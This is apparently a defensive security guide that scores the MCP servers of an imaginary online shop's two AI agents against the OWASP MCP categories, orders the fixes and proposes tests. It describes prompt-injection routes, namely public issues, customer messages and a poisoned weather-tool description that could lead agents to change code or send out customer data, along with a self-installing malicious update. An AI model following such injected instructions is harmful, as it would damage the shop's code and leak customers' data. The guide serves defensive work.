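Suppose an online shop has two AI agents, one for its programmers and one for customer support. A search of its network and settings files finds four servers:

- The programmers' agent uses a code server hosted by the company that stores the shop's code. Its token lets the agent change every repository, public or private, but the agent's job is to answer issues in the public one.
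- The support agent uses a community database server, which a volunteer wrote. It runs on employees' laptops, installs its newest version automatically and can change every table.
- An employee built an in-house demo and never registered it. It is on the public internet without a login and has its own account on the customer database.
- The support agent also uses a small company's weather server to explain late deliveries. The server needs no password.

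The shop marks the categories that apply and scores its main findings with OWASP's grid for likelihood and impact. These scores are judgements about an imaginary company.

| Finding | OWASP beta | Likelihood | Impact | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use the demo's database account | MCP07, MCP09 | High | High | Critical |
| A stranger's issue can mislead an agent that can change all the code | MCP02, MCP06 | High | High | Critical |
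| A customer's message can mislead an agent that can change all the data | MCP02, MCP06 | High | High | Critical |
| A harmful update to the database server would install itself | MCP04 | Medium | High | High |
| The weather tool's description could make the agent send out customer data | MCP03 | Medium | High | High |

The shop then estimates how long each remedy would take and how much risk would remain.

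| Order | Action | Severity afterwards | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the demo offline and replace its database password | Finding closed | 2 hours |
| 2 | Limit the code token to reading and answering issues in the public repository | Medium | 2 hours |
| 3 | Move the weather server to an agent with no other tools | Low | 15 minutes |
| 4 | Give the database server a read-only account that shows only the orders of the customer who is asking | Medium | 1 day |
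| 5 | Review the database server's code and pin that version | Medium | 3 days |

The first action needs both parts, because an attacker may already have copied the password. The shop should also save the demo's logs before shutting it down. The weather server comes third, ahead of a critical finding, because moving it delays the database work by only 15 minutes.

The fourth action is worth taking before the fifth because it is quicker and limits what a harmful update could do to the database. It doesn't protect the laptop, since the server can still read the user's files. A sandbox would be a good sixth action. An allowlist and a gateway with full logs could follow, because the shop needs a complete inventory before it can block unlisted servers without interrupting useful work. If the shop suspects that someone has already stolen data, it should start better logging much sooner.

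The order depends on the scores. If the demo held only invented data, its impact would be low, its severity would fall to Medium and it could wait. But the shop would have to find the demo to learn this, so the search would still come first.

### Working down the list from MCP01

If the shop had followed OWASP's numbering instead, it would have begun by searching its known servers for leaked secrets. It might have replaced the code token with a new one that had the same excessive permissions. It would then have narrowed the code and database permissions under MCP02, separated the weather server under MCP03, and pinned the database server under MCP04.

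The first four categories therefore produce four of the five actions, in nearly the same order. The fifth action, dealing with the demo server, would wait until MCP07 if the shop already knew about the server, and until MCP09 if it didn't. In the second case, if each category took a week, strangers could use the customer database for eight weeks before the shop started looking for the server.

A four-week plan from the training company Practical DevSecOps uses a different order from OWASP's list but has a similar weakness. It covers command injection and the supply chain in the second week, and leaves shadow servers and the allowlist until the fourth. A team could keep most of this plan and move the search for shadow servers to the first day.

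### Testing and repeating

A test should check the control as well as the model's response to one prompt. For the second action, the shop could open an issue in its public repository that asks the agent to read a private one. If the model ignores the request, that shows little, because the model might follow the same request worded differently. The shop should also try to open the private repository directly with the agent's token. The code service should refuse access, whatever the model does.

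The other actions need similar tests. Someone outside the company's network should try to reach the demo and log in with its old password. Attempts to change an order or read another customer's order through the database account should fail. A new release of the database server should not install itself when a laptop restarts.

The shop should repeat the procedure when a server changes its tools, version or operator, or when somebody connects another server to an agent. If the support team gave its agent an email tool, for example, the shop would have to score the database server again.
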